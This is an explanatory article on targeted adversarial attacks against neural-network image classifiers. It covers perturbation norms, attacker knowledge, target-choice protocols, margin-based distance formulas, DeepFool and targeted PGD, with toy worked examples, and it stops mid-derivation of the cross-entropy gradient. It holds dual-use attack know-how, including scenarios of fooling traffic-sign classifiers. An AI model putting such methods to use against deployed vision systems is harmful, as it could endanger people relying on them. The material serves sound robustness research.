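# Targeted adversarial attacks on image classifiers and how margins explain their success

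## What is a targeted attack on an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial attack alters a picture slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. For example, the attacker may want the classifier to label a photograph of a dog "airplane", in which case any other label counts as a failure. Whether the attack works depends on the classifier, the picture, the target label and how much the attacker may change the picture. One way to relate these factors is to examine margins, which are the gaps between the classifier's scores for competing labels, and how fast a change in the picture can close them.

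Targeted attacks on deep networks came before untargeted ones. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) picked a label and searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it that label. Their examples included photographs altered so that AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, labelled them all as ostriches.

### From pixels to a prediction

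To a computer, a colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Inception v3, a classifier common in this literature, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, which makes 268,203 numbers. Researchers usually scale them to lie between 0 and 1. The network's layers turn this list, x, into one raw score for each of K classes. These scores are the logits, z_1 to z_K. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

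p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The resulting probabilities are positive and sum to one. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit because the exponential preserves order.

Suppose an image classifier has only three classes, all traffic signs, and produces the logits 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0 for a photograph of a stop sign. Their exponentials are 54.6, 12.2 and 2.7, which sum to 69.5. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the probabilities in the table. The last two columns show what this invented classifier might return after an attacker alters the photograph.

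| Class | Logit, original photo | Probability | Logit, altered photo | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4.0 | 0.786 | 2.8 | 0.351 |
| Yield | 2.5 | 0.175 | 3.3 | 0.578 |
| Speed limit | 1.0 | 0.039 | 1.2 | 0.071 |

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding 10 to every logit would multiply every exponential by the same factor and leave the probabilities unchanged. On the original photo, the logit for "stop" is 1.5 higher than the logit for "yield" and 3.0 higher than the logit for "speed limit". These gaps are called pairwise margins.

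### Any wrong label, or one in particular

C(x) is the predicted class for an image x, y is the source class (the class of the unaltered image), and δ is the perturbation, the list of changes that the attacker adds to x. An untargeted attack succeeds if C(x + δ) ≠ y. A targeted attack has a target class t, different from y, and succeeds only if C(x + δ) = t. The altered photo in the table succeeds as an untargeted attack and as a targeted attack with the target "yield", but it fails as a targeted attack with the target "speed limit", even though the classifier is wrong.

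Each goal has its own distance. The targeted distance d_t(x) is the size of the smallest δ for which C(x + δ) = t, with x + δ still a valid image. The input margin d(x) is the size of the smallest δ for which C(x + δ) ≠ y. Any image that the classifier does not label y must carry some other particular label, so the region of wrong answers is simply the regions of the individual wrong classes put together. The nearest point in that combined region is the nearest of the points that the separate regions offer:

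d(x) = min over all t ≠ y of d_t(x)

If "yield" begins 0.5 away from the stop-sign photo and "speed limit" begins 1.2 away, the input margin is 0.5. An attacker who can change the photo by up to 0.8 can cause an error but cannot reach "speed limit". *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) expresses the same relation by treating an untargeted attack as a targeted one that accepts any incorrect label as its target.

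It follows that no target is closer than the nearest error. This holds for the true distances, but an attack gives only an upper bound on them, since a better search might find a smaller change that also works. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes an untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate substitute for attacking every target in turn and keeping the closest result. In the paper's measurements on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the untargeted method DeepFool made changes with an average Euclidean length of 0.85, while the paper's own targeted attack reached even the hardest of the nine wrong classes with an average of 0.51. By the equation, a chosen error can't require a smaller change than the nearest error does, so DeepFool's larger average reflects a less accurate search.

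An untargeted attack can also use a target class during its search. The method in *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) first pushes an image away from its source class and tracks which wrong class scores highest. Once the same class has stayed highest for a set number of steps, the method adopts it as a target and pushes the image toward it. The attack is still untargeted, because any change of label ends the search and counts as success.

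The choice of error matters because some errors have worse consequences than others. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign will probably still slow down at the junction, but one that mistakes it for a speed limit sign may drive straight through. An attacker who accepts any error will often get a milder one. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) examined 115,695 adversarial examples made from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that about 60% were misclassified into one of the model's top three predicted classes and about 70% into one of its top five. Arbitrary errors can still cause harm. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) tests a "service disruption" scenario in which the attacker doesn't control which sign the model sees, because an unpredictable change can be enough to make a vehicle brake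 or accelerate suddenly.

### How large a change may be

Researchers usually measure the size of a change to an image with one of two norms. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, so an L-infinity limit lets the attacker alter every pixel value as long as none changes by more than the limit. A third measure, L0, counts how many pixels changed. Carlini and Wagner caution that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly.

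Sizes measured in different norms can't be compared directly. A common L-infinity limit is 16/255, or 16 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Changing all 268,203 values of an Inception image by that much would produce an L2 change of about 32.5. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack steered such images into randomly chosen classes with an average L2 change of 0.96, equivalent to changing every value by about half a brightness step. The same change per value also produces a larger L2 change in a larger image, so *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) divides the squared L2 length by the number of values to compare images of different resolutions.

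Some attacks work within a fixed perturbation budget. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain held at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference. For each batch of images, the organisers drew an L-infinity budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, and they clipped any altered image that exceeded it. A perfect attack with budget ε would succeed exactly on the images whose targeted distance is at most ε.

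Other attacks, including those of Szegedy and colleagues and of Carlini and Wagner, look for the smallest change that works and so estimate the targeted distance. With one distance per image, a researcher can calculate the success rate at any budget, whereas a fixed-budget experiment gives the rate at only one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues summarise their curves of success rate against distortion by the distortion at which 90% of attacks succeed. However, an attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the image barely inside the new class, and the contest report notes that rounding the pixels to whole brightness steps can sometimes undo it. Carlini and Wagner round their images and, where this undoes the attack, adjust individual pixels until it works again.

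Success rates from the two designs are not comparable. Carlini and Wagner counted a success whenever an attack reached the target, however large the change, so their 100% doesn't mean that every attack would succeed within a budget of 16/255. Budgets can differ even within one paper. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) allowed untargeted attacks 16/255 and targeted attacks 32/255, on the grounds that targets are much harder to hit among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Comparing its two success rates would therefore understate how much harder targeted attacks are.

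### What the attacker knows

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the whole model, including its architecture and every trained weight. The attacker can therefore calculate exactly how each logit responds to a small change in each pixel, and most published attacks start from this calculation.

A black-box attacker does not have the model's weights. The contest report separates black-box attackers who may query the model from those who may not. An attacker with query access submits images and sees either the probabilities of all classes or only the winning label. The attacker can use these outputs to search directly for an altered image that works, or to train a substitute model that imitates the original and can be inspected. An attacker without query access has to build the altered image on some other model and hope that it works on the target. Competitors in the contest's attack tracks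 were in this position, since they submitted their programs without access to the defences used to test them. Carlini and Wagner assume white-box access, arguing that a substitute model can give a black-box attacker something close to it.

An attacker may also be unable to feed pixel values directly into the model. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) computed their perturbations with full knowledge of Inception v3, but printed the images and photographed them with a phone, so they no longer controlled the exact pixel values. Many of the photographs still fooled the classifier.

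### How experiments assign targets

Someone has to decide which wrong class each image should become. The usual protocols are these:

| Protocol | Target for each image |
|---|---|
| Random, or average case | A wrong class drawn at random |
| Most likely | The wrong class with the highest logit on the unaltered image (the runner-up class, if the image is correctly classified) |
| Least likely | The class with the lowest logit on the unaltered image |
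| Best case | Attack every wrong class, keep the easiest |
| Worst case | Attack every wrong class, keep the hardest |

The first three require checking the logits at most once. The best and worst cases, which Carlini and Wagner introduced alongside the average case, require a separate attack for every wrong class, or 999 attacks per image on ImageNet. They sampled 100 classes there instead. A sample can miss the easiest and hardest classes, so it can make the best case look harder than it is and the worst case look easier.

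Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio chose the least likely class as the target because ImageNet contains many near-identical categories, and an untargeted attack may only swap one breed of sled dog for another. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so misclassifying an image as that class counts as a more interesting mistake. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) also targets the least likely class and mentions a random class as the alternative.

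The protocol for choosing the target class can almost entirely determine the result. Carlini and Wagner tested the fast gradient sign method, which changes all pixels in a single step, on their CIFAR-10 classifier. It succeeded on 99% of images in the best case, 51% in the average case and 1% in the worst case. Their own L2 attack always succeeded under all three protocols, but the average distance between the original and altered images rose from 0.17 in the best case to 0.33 in the average case and 0.51 in the worst case.

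Comparisons between attacks are just as sensitive to the choice of target class. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) built perturbations on one ImageNet model, tested them on another, and varied the target from the second-ranked class down to the thousandth. With a standard loss function, the success rate fell from 77.4% to 7.0%. With a modified loss, it fell only from 92.4% to 66.3%, so the modified loss's lead grew from 15 points to about 59.

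Averages over random targets also hide a lot of variation. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), a single attack method turned images into "bicycle" 95.3% of the time and into "road" 14.6% of the time on the same network. Success also depends on the source class. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (2021) reports that, for the target "snake", success ranged from 32% on images of clothing to 84% on images of monkeys. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) found that its measurements fluctuated heavily when targets were drawn at random, and attributes this to some targets being harder than others, since a cat is easier to turn into a dog than into an airplane. A reported success rate of 80% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who chose the targets and how.

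### What counts as a success

The targeted success rate is the share of the N attacked images for which C(x + δ) = t. The rate of label change is the share for which C(x + δ) ≠ y. Every targeted success is also a label change, so the targeted success rate cannot exceed the rate of label change on the same altered images.

The NIPS contest scored its two attack tracks by these two rules, averaged over all the defences. The best untargeted entry scored 0.78 and the best targeted entry 0.40. *Logit Margin Matters* shows a similar gap on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, where its attack with one common loss reached 16% by the targeted measure and 51% by the untargeted one. If a paper calls its attacks targeted but reports only the drop in the classifier's accuracy, that figure measures label changes, and the targeted rate could be anywhere below it.

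The success rate also depends on which images are counted. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is 80% accurate, a best-case attack succeeds on a fifth of the images without changing them. For ImageNet, they attacked only images that the model had classified correctly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compute a separate rate for each target class, excluding images that belong to that class or that the model already assigns to it. They report the average rate over all targets and the rate for the hardest target.

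"Predicted as t" can also be defined more loosely. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) requires the target to rank first on the model used to build the attack. On other models, it counts an attack as successful if the target ranks in the top five, because the first-place success rate was low for every method it compared. A top-three rule would count every attack on the three-sign classifier above as successful, even if the attack didn't change the image.

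## How do margins between class scores set the distance to a target class?

In the stop-sign example, the pairwise margin was 1.5 for "yield" and 3.0 for "speed limit". An attacker's budget limits changes to the pixels, not the logits, so the photograph's distance to each wrong class also depends on how quickly changing the pixels can close that class's margin. "Speed limit" could be easier to reach than "yield", despite its larger margin, if that margin closes fast enough.

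### Margins in scores and margins in pixels

The word "margin" can mean a gap between scores or a distance in pixels, and usage differs between papers. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, use the bare word for the distance. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call the distance the input margin and the score gap the logit margin. Five quantities need separate names:

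| Quantity | Definition | Measured in |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise margin | z_y − z_t, for one target class t | Score |
| Logit margin | The smallest pairwise margin over all t ≠ y | Score |
| Target margin | z_t minus the highest other logit | Score |
| Input margin, d(x) | Size of the smallest change that alters the prediction | Image change |
| Targeted distance, d_t(x) | Size of the smallest change that makes the prediction t | Image change |

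The unaltered stop-sign photo has a logit margin of 1.5. Its target margins are −1.5 for "yield" and −3.0 for "speed limit". On any correctly classified image, the target margin is the pairwise margin with its sign reversed, because the source class has the highest logit. The two can differ in size once the attacker changes the image. The altered photo had logits of 2.8 for "stop", 3.3 for "yield" and 1.2 for "speed limit", so the pairwise margin between "stop" and "speed limit" is 1.6. The target margin for "speed limit" is 1.2 − 3.3 = −2.1, because "yield" now has the highest logit and the attacker needs the "speed limit" logit to exceed it too.

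The score margins can also define the distances. Ding and colleagues describe the input margin as the size of the smallest change that brings the logit margin down to zero or below. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack*, write the targeted version in the same way:

d_t(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that z_t(x + δ) ≥ z_k(x + δ) for every other class k

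The smallest change that reaches the target class t makes t tie with at least one other class, and a slightly larger change puts it ahead. Finding this smallest change is hard for a deep network. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes even the untargeted problem as NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives most of the answer.

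### Functional and geometric margins

The distinction between score and distance comes from linear classifiers. *CS229 Lecture Notes* (Ng and Ma, 2019) describes a classifier with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, that computes the score w·x + b, where x is the input, w contains one weight per input value, and b is a constant. The sign of the score determines the class. The functional margin is the score multiplied by the correct label, so it is positive when the classifier is right.

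Doubling w and b doubles the functional margin of every image but leaves every prediction unchanged. The functional margin can therefore be made as large as one likes without moving the boundary at all. The geometric margin removes this freedom by dividing by the length of w. To derive it, Ng and Ma start at an image x on the positive side and walk a distance γ straight toward the boundary, which means moving against the direction of w. The walk ends at x − γw/‖w‖, where the score must be zero:

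w·(x − γw/‖w‖) + b = 0, so γ = (w·x + b)/‖w‖

Logits can also be rescaled in classifiers with many classes. Doubling the stop-sign logits to 8, 5 and 2 raises the probability of "stop" from 0.786 to 0.950. If the classifier's last layer doubles the logits of every image, no image changes its label and no boundary moves. A logit margin of 1.5 therefore gives no information about distance by itself, and a network with larger logit margins is not necessarily harder to attack.

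### The distance formula for many classes

A linear classifier with K classes computes z_k = w_k·x + b_k for each class. When the attacker adds δ to the image, the pairwise margin becomes

z_y(x + δ) − z_t(x + δ) = z_y(x) − z_t(x) + (w_y − w_t)·δ

The attacker wants the last term to be as negative as possible. Among all changes of L2 length r, the best one points directly against w_y − w_t, and it reduces the margin by r‖w_y − w_t‖₂. The margin reaches zero when r equals

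(z_y − z_t) / ‖w_y − w_t‖₂

This is the L2 distance from the image to the pairwise boundary, where classes y and t have equal scores. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) describes the numerator as a distance to cover and the denominator as the speed of covering it, so the ratio measures how hard the target class is to reach.

How quickly a change to the image closes the gap between two logits depends on the difference between their weight vectors, not on the length of either. If two breeds of dog have nearly the same weights, most changes to the pixels will raise or lower both logits together, so even a small gap between them may take a large change to close.

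The logit margin would reliably identify the nearest class if all the speeds were equal. Ngnawé and colleagues make this point about the last layer of a deep network, which is a linear classifier. Its inputs are features, numbers that the earlier layers compute from the pixels. If the weight vectors of all classes are equally far apart, the logit margin is proportional to the distance from the nearest boundary in feature space. This distance is not the input margin, because an attacker can change the features only by changing pixels.

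### Why an L-infinity budget uses the L1 norm

Under an L-infinity budget of ε, moving one pixel value leaves just as much freedom to move the others. The best plan is therefore to move every value by the full ε in whichever direction narrows the gap. If v = w_y − w_t, value i contributes ε|v_i|, and the total reduction is

ε(|v_1| + |v_2| + … + |v_n|) = ε‖v‖₁

The L-infinity distance to the pairwise boundary is therefore (z_y − z_t)/‖v‖₁. Under an L2 budget, the attacker has one total length to divide among the pixels, and gains most by changing each pixel in proportion to its influence. In general, the speed is the dual norm of v, which is the fastest possible change per unit of budget. The L2 norm is its own dual, and the L1 norm is the dual of L-infinity. Zhang and colleagues use the same rule to choose the direction of a step, taking the gradient itself for L2 and only the signs of its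 entries for L-infinity.

In an image with many pixels, tiny changes to every pixel can together close a large gap between class scores. Suppose that each of the 268,203 values in an Inception v3 image has an influence of 0.01 on a gap of 10. The L2 norm of these influences is about 5.2, so the L2 distance is 1.93. Their L1 norm is about 2,682, so the L-infinity distance is 0.0037, slightly less than one brightness step out of 255.

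These formulas leave out the limits on pixel values. A pixel that is already fully white can't become brighter, even if the attack requires it. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* accounts for these limits by projecting the image onto the part of the linear boundary that lies within the valid range. The limits can lengthen the distance but never shorten it, because they remove some of the attacker's options.

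### A runner-up that is farthest away

A classifier with four classes and two input values, x₁ and x₂, shows that the gaps between class scores can be misleading. Its logits are A = 3, B = 2 + 0.4x₁, C = 1 + 2x₂ and D = x₁ + x₂. For simplicity, the input values can be any numbers. The original image is the origin, x₁ = x₂ = 0, where the classifier predicts A.

| Target | Logit at the origin | Gap to A | L2 speed | L2 distance to the boundary with A | L-infinity distance to the boundary with A |
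|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 1.41 | 2.12 | 1.5 |

B is the runner-up class, but its boundary is the farthest in both norms. Its gap is only 1, but it shrinks by just 0.4 per unit change in x₁ and doesn't depend on x₂. C's gap is twice as large but shrinks five times as fast. Zhang and colleagues point out the same problem in attacks that always move toward the wrong class with the highest logit, since another class may be closer. For this reason, a later method of choosing targets divides each gap by a gradient norm.

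### When another class gets in the way

The L2 distance of 2.12 for D is the distance from the origin to (1.5, 1.5), the nearest point where A and D tie. Both have a logit of 3 there, but C has a logit of 4, so the classifier predicts C. Along the straight path from the origin through this point, C overtakes A at (1, 1) and then stays exactly 1 ahead of D, so the classifier never predicts D, however far the attacker continues.

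D has to beat all three other classes, which gives three conditions:

- D beats A when x₁ + x₂ > 3.
- D beats B when 0.6x₁ + x₂ > 2.
- D beats C when x₁ − x₂ > 1.

The squared L2 length of a change is x₁² + x₂² = ½[(x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)²]. The conditions for A and C make this at least ½(9 + 1) = 5, so the length is at least √5. The point (2, 1) has this length. At that point, A, C and D tie with logits of 3, B has 2.8, and any further step in the same direction makes the prediction D. The targeted distance is therefore √5, or about 2.24, compared with 2.12 to the pairwise boundary. The corresponding L-infinity distances are 2 and 1.5. The better route uses less of x₂ because increasing x₂ raises C's logit twice as much as D's.

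The difference can be much larger. If D's logit is x₂ alone, the formula gives a distance of 3 to D's boundary with A. D now beats A only when x₂ is above 3, and beats C only when x₂ is below −1. No input satisfies both conditions, so the classifier never predicts D and the targeted distance is infinite. The logits of A and C average 2 + x₂, which is always 2 above D's logit, so at least one of the two must beat D.

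*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) calls such classes unargmaxable. The researchers checked 150 language and translation models, whose classes are words or pieces of words, and found unargmaxable classes in 13. The affected classes were mostly rare and noisy. This happens when the last layer has too few input features for its number of classes, as in this example with two inputs and four classes. Inception v3 computes its 1,000 ImageNet logits from 2,048 features, so a shortage of features shouldn't make any of its classes unreachable.

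A pairwise boundary distance is only a lower bound on the targeted distance. Wherever the classifier predicts the target t, the logit of t is at least as high as that of the source class y, so any path there from the original image must meet the boundary where the two logits are equal. This holds for deep networks as well as linear ones, as long as the logits change continuously. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) show the difference in the optimisation problems they set out in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*. For each pairwise boundary, they require one wrong class to match the source class, whereas for a targeted attack they require the target to match or beat every other class, which means 999 conditions on ImageNet.

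In a linear classifier without pixel limits, the bound is exact for the class with the nearest boundary. If another class scored higher than y at that point, its own boundary would be nearer still. The input margin is therefore the smallest of the pairwise distances, which is 1 in the four-class example. The formula can underestimate the distance only for targets farther away, and an attacker with a fixed target may well have to aim for one of them.

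Papers also define the boundary between two classes differently. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, include every point where the two logits tie, so (1.5, 1.5) lies on the boundary between A and D. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) includes only points where an arbitrarily small change can switch the prediction from one class to the other, which excludes (1.5, 1.5). The stricter definition doesn't always give the targeted distance either, because the target's region may not touch the source's region. For example, with one input x and logits A = 3, C = 1 + 2x and D = −5 + 4x, an attacker increasing x from 0 enters C's region at x = 1 and D's at x = 3. A and D tie only at x = 2, which is inside C's region, so their regions share no border.

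### Using the formula on a deep network

A deep network has no fixed vector w_y − w_t from the pixels to the gap. The gradient of the pairwise margin takes its place. It lists how fast z_y − z_t changes with each pixel value at the image x. The estimated distance is

(z_y(x) − z_t(x)) / ‖∇z_y(x) − ∇z_t(x)‖

with the L2 norm for an L2 budget and the L1 norm for an L-infinity budget. Researchers call this a first-order estimate, or a local linearisation, because it replaces the network with the linear function that matches it at x. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) uses the L2 version to check whether storing a network's weights at lower precision might move a boundary past an image.

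The estimate assumes that the speed measured at x stays the same all the way to the boundary. *Neural Expansion* (2026) keeps the error term, which shows where this assumption enters. Along a fixed direction, the true distance is (gap + R)/speed, where R is the part of the change in the gap that the linear function leaves out. With a gap of 1, a speed of 0.5 and an R of 0.2, the estimate is 2 and the true distance is 2.4. If the speed is 0.1 instead, the estimate is 10 and the true distance is 12, so small errors in the logits matter most where the gap closes slowly.

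For many networks, the formula is exact over a small enough distance. A ReLU unit, a very common component, passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between passing on its input and replacing it with zero, the whole network is one linear function. Croce and colleagues use this property to divide the space of images into linear regions, within each of which they can find the smallest adversarial change exactly. Doing this in every region would give the exact input margin, but there are far too many regions. Their attack instead checks 400 or 500 of them, sampling near the best boundary point found so far. The estimate at x fails once the route to the boundary leaves the linear region around x, which may be much smaller than the distance to the boundary.

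Leaving the region matters less if the gradient changes only slightly from one region to the next. Melamed and colleagues argue that this is typical at what they call the mesoscopic scale, the usual distance between an image and its nearest adversarial examples. They define a network as locally linear at this scale if moving that far changes the gradient by only a small fraction of its size. They prove a version of this for two-layer networks, assuming that the data lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace and that the attacker moves perpendicular to it. The theorem also requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ordinary ReLU. For larger networks they rely on experiments, in which a linear approximation predicted the outputs well along both random and adversarial steps.

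### DeepFool repeats the linear step

A natural response to a changing gradient is to measure it again along the way. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned this idea into an untargeted attack:

1. Calculate the logits and their gradients at the current image.
2. For each wrong class, divide its gap to the source class by the norm of the difference between their gradients.
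3. Take the class with the smallest result and move the image to the linear estimate of its boundary.
4. Repeat until the label changes.

The attack also lengthens the final change by 2%, because the steps often end on the boundary rather than past it. With two classes, the procedure is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) describes a targeted version, in which every step moves toward the chosen class instead of the nearest one.

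Repeating the calculation can correct a first estimate that is too small, but not one that is too large. Let s be the change to a single pixel, and suppose the gap to the only other class is 3 − 4s + s². The gap starts at 3 and initially shrinks at a rate of 4, so the first estimate is 0.75. The gap actually closes at s = 1 because the rate falls as s increases. Repeating the calculation moves the pixel to 0.975 and then 0.9997. Now suppose the gap is 3 − 2s − s², which also starts at 3 and closes at s = 1, but shrinks faster as s increases. The first estimate is 1.5. DeepFool moves directly to 1.5 and stops there because the label has changed, so the change is 50% larger than necessary.

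Repeating the step can also deal with another class that outscores the target, provided the attack measures the target margin. In the four-class example, the first step toward D leads to (1.5, 1.5), where A and D are tied but C leads D by 1. An attack that measures only the gap between A and D stops there. An attack that measures the target margin, which is −1, can take another linear step to close the gap between C and D. This step leads to (2, 1), the best point.

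Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that their method, DeepFool, is greedy and may miss the smallest change that fools a classifier. It was still a large improvement in 2015. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time, DeepFool's changes averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 length, while the fast gradient sign method needed 4.7% to fool the network on 90% of images.

The one-step estimate can be too high or too low, as the single-pixel example shows, but repeating the step until the attack succeeds gives an upper bound. Which distance it bounds depends on what counts as success. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) counts any misclassification as success, even when a run aims at a particular class, so its results give upper bounds on the input margin. Only a change that makes the classifier predict t gives an upper bound on the targeted distance to t.

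### How curvature breaks the formula

With more than one pixel, the boundary can curve, and the rate at which the gap shrinks can still vary. Suppose the source image is at (0, 0) and the gap to the target is 1 − x₂ − x₁². The gradient at the origin points along the x₂ axis and has length 1, so the formula gives a distance of 1 and leads to (0, 1). This point is on the boundary, a parabola that bends back toward the image on both sides. The points (0.71, 0.5) and (−0.71, 0.5) are also on the boundary, but only 0.87 from the image. DeepFool would reach (0, 1) in one step and miss these closer points. If the gap were 1 − x₂ + x₁² instead, the boundary would bend away from the image, and (0, 1) would be the nearest point.

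*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) measures this bending with the largest ball that fits inside one class's region and touches the boundary at a given point. The curvature is one divided by the ball's radius, so a large ball means a nearly flat boundary. In the parabola example, the largest ball on the image's side of (0, 1) has a radius of 0.5. The image is 1 away from (0, 1), beyond the ball's centre, so (0, 1) is not the nearest boundary point.

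Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, tested how far DeepFool's results are from the minimum. The smallest L2 change must end on the boundary and meet it at a right angle. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, DeepFool's changes often went past the boundary, and many met it at a slant. Shortening a change that ends on the boundary even slightly would restore the original label, but the share of images that still fooled the classifier dropped sharply only when the researchers shortened the changes to about 90% of their length.

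The same paper proves that DeepFool's steps converge to the boundary between two classes if the boundary is close enough and the gradient near the image is never too small and never changes too quickly. The proof doesn't guarantee that the change meets the boundary at a right angle, so SuperDeepFool adds a correction. After DeepFool reaches the boundary, the attack measures the gradient there, projects the change onto that direction, and repeats both stages. This cut the median L2 change from 0.15 to 0.10 and raised the number of gradient calculations from 14 to 32. DeepFool's median distance was therefore at least 50% too long on this network, which is consistent with the excess Carlini and Wagner found when they compared it with their own attack. A change that meets the boundary at a right angle still may not be minimal, as the change to (0, 1) in the parabola example shows.

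How much a decision boundary curves depends on the direction. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that a network with standard training had almost no curvature in most directions but high curvature in a few adversarial ones. Paiton and colleagues confirmed this pattern on CIFAR-10 networks using a new measurement method. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary bent toward the image in some directions and away from it in others. Curvature was notably larger in the directions their attack found than in random directions. An estimate that works well for random changes may therefore be much less accurate for the changes an attacker would choose.

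Assuming flat boundaries can also fail to explain how vulnerable a network is. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) studies single changes that fool a classifier on most images. A model with locally flat boundaries predicted that these changes might have to be much larger than they really were, and the paper explains the difference by the boundaries' curvature.

Training also affects the formula's accuracy. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify attacked images correctly, made the boundaries flatter and moved them farther from the images. The training method affected flatness and distance much more than the network's architecture or accuracy did. A flatter boundary is closer to what the linear formula assumes, but the gradient can change more over the greater distance.

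## How does an attack push an image toward the chosen class?

DeepFool jumps to an estimated boundary and jumps again if it falls short. Most targeted attacks instead take many small steps to lower a loss, which measures how far the classifier is from predicting the target class. The gradient of the loss sets the direction of each step. If the loss is poorly chosen, an attack can fail even when a suitable altered image lies well within the budget.

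### Targeted projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches within a fixed budget. With an L-infinity budget of ε, the targeted version works as follows:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Calculate the loss for the target class t and its gradient with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each pixel value by a step size α in the direction that lowers the loss.
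4. Pull back any value that now differs from the original by more than ε or lies outside the valid range.
5. Repeat for a set number of steps.

In symbols, one round is

x_new = P(x_old − α · sign(∇L_t(x_old)))

where L_t is the loss for the target class and P is the correction in step 4. The untargeted version uses the loss for the source class y and adds the step, which moves the image away from y.

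A common choice for L_t is the cross-entropy, −log p_t. It is zero when the classifier gives the target class a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The four-class linear classifier from the previous section had the logits A = 3, B = 2 + 0.4x₁, C = 1 + 2x₂ and D = x₁ + x₂. With D as the target, a budget of 2.5 and a step size of 0.5, PGD on the cross-entropy takes this route:

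| Step | (x₁, x₂) | A | B | C | D | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 3 | 2.2 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.4 | 3 | 2 | A and C |
| 3 | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 2.6 | 4 | 3 | C |
| 4 | (2, 1) | 3 | 2.8 | 3 | 3 | A, C and D |
| 5 | (2.5, 1.5) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | C and D |
| 6 | (2.5, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | D |

At step 3, C has a probability of about 0.50. Lowering x₂ reduces C's logit twice as fast as D's, so the next step lowers x₂ while still raising x₁. At step 6, x₁ reaches the budget's limit of 2.5, and the classifier predicts D.

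The zigzag comes from the fixed step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, replace it with a schedule called Auto-PGD. The step size starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints, the program halves it if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps improved the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, the program resumes from the best image so far.

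In untargeted tests on 43 models, the choice of loss mattered more than the schedule. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Ordinary PGD with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, and Auto-PGD, which changes the schedule, left 54.00%. Ordinary PGD with a margin loss left 50.42%.

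### The cross-entropy gradient

Writing out the softmax gives the cross-entropy in terms of the logits:

−log p_t = −z_t + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The derivative of the second term with respect to z_k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is p_k. The first term contributes −1 for the target class and nothing for the others. The gradient in the logits is therefore p minus the one-hot target, a list with 1 in position t and 0 everywhere else. Because the probabilities sum to one, the gradient in the pixels is

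∇(−log p_t) = sum over k ≠ t of p_k(∇z_k − ∇z_t)

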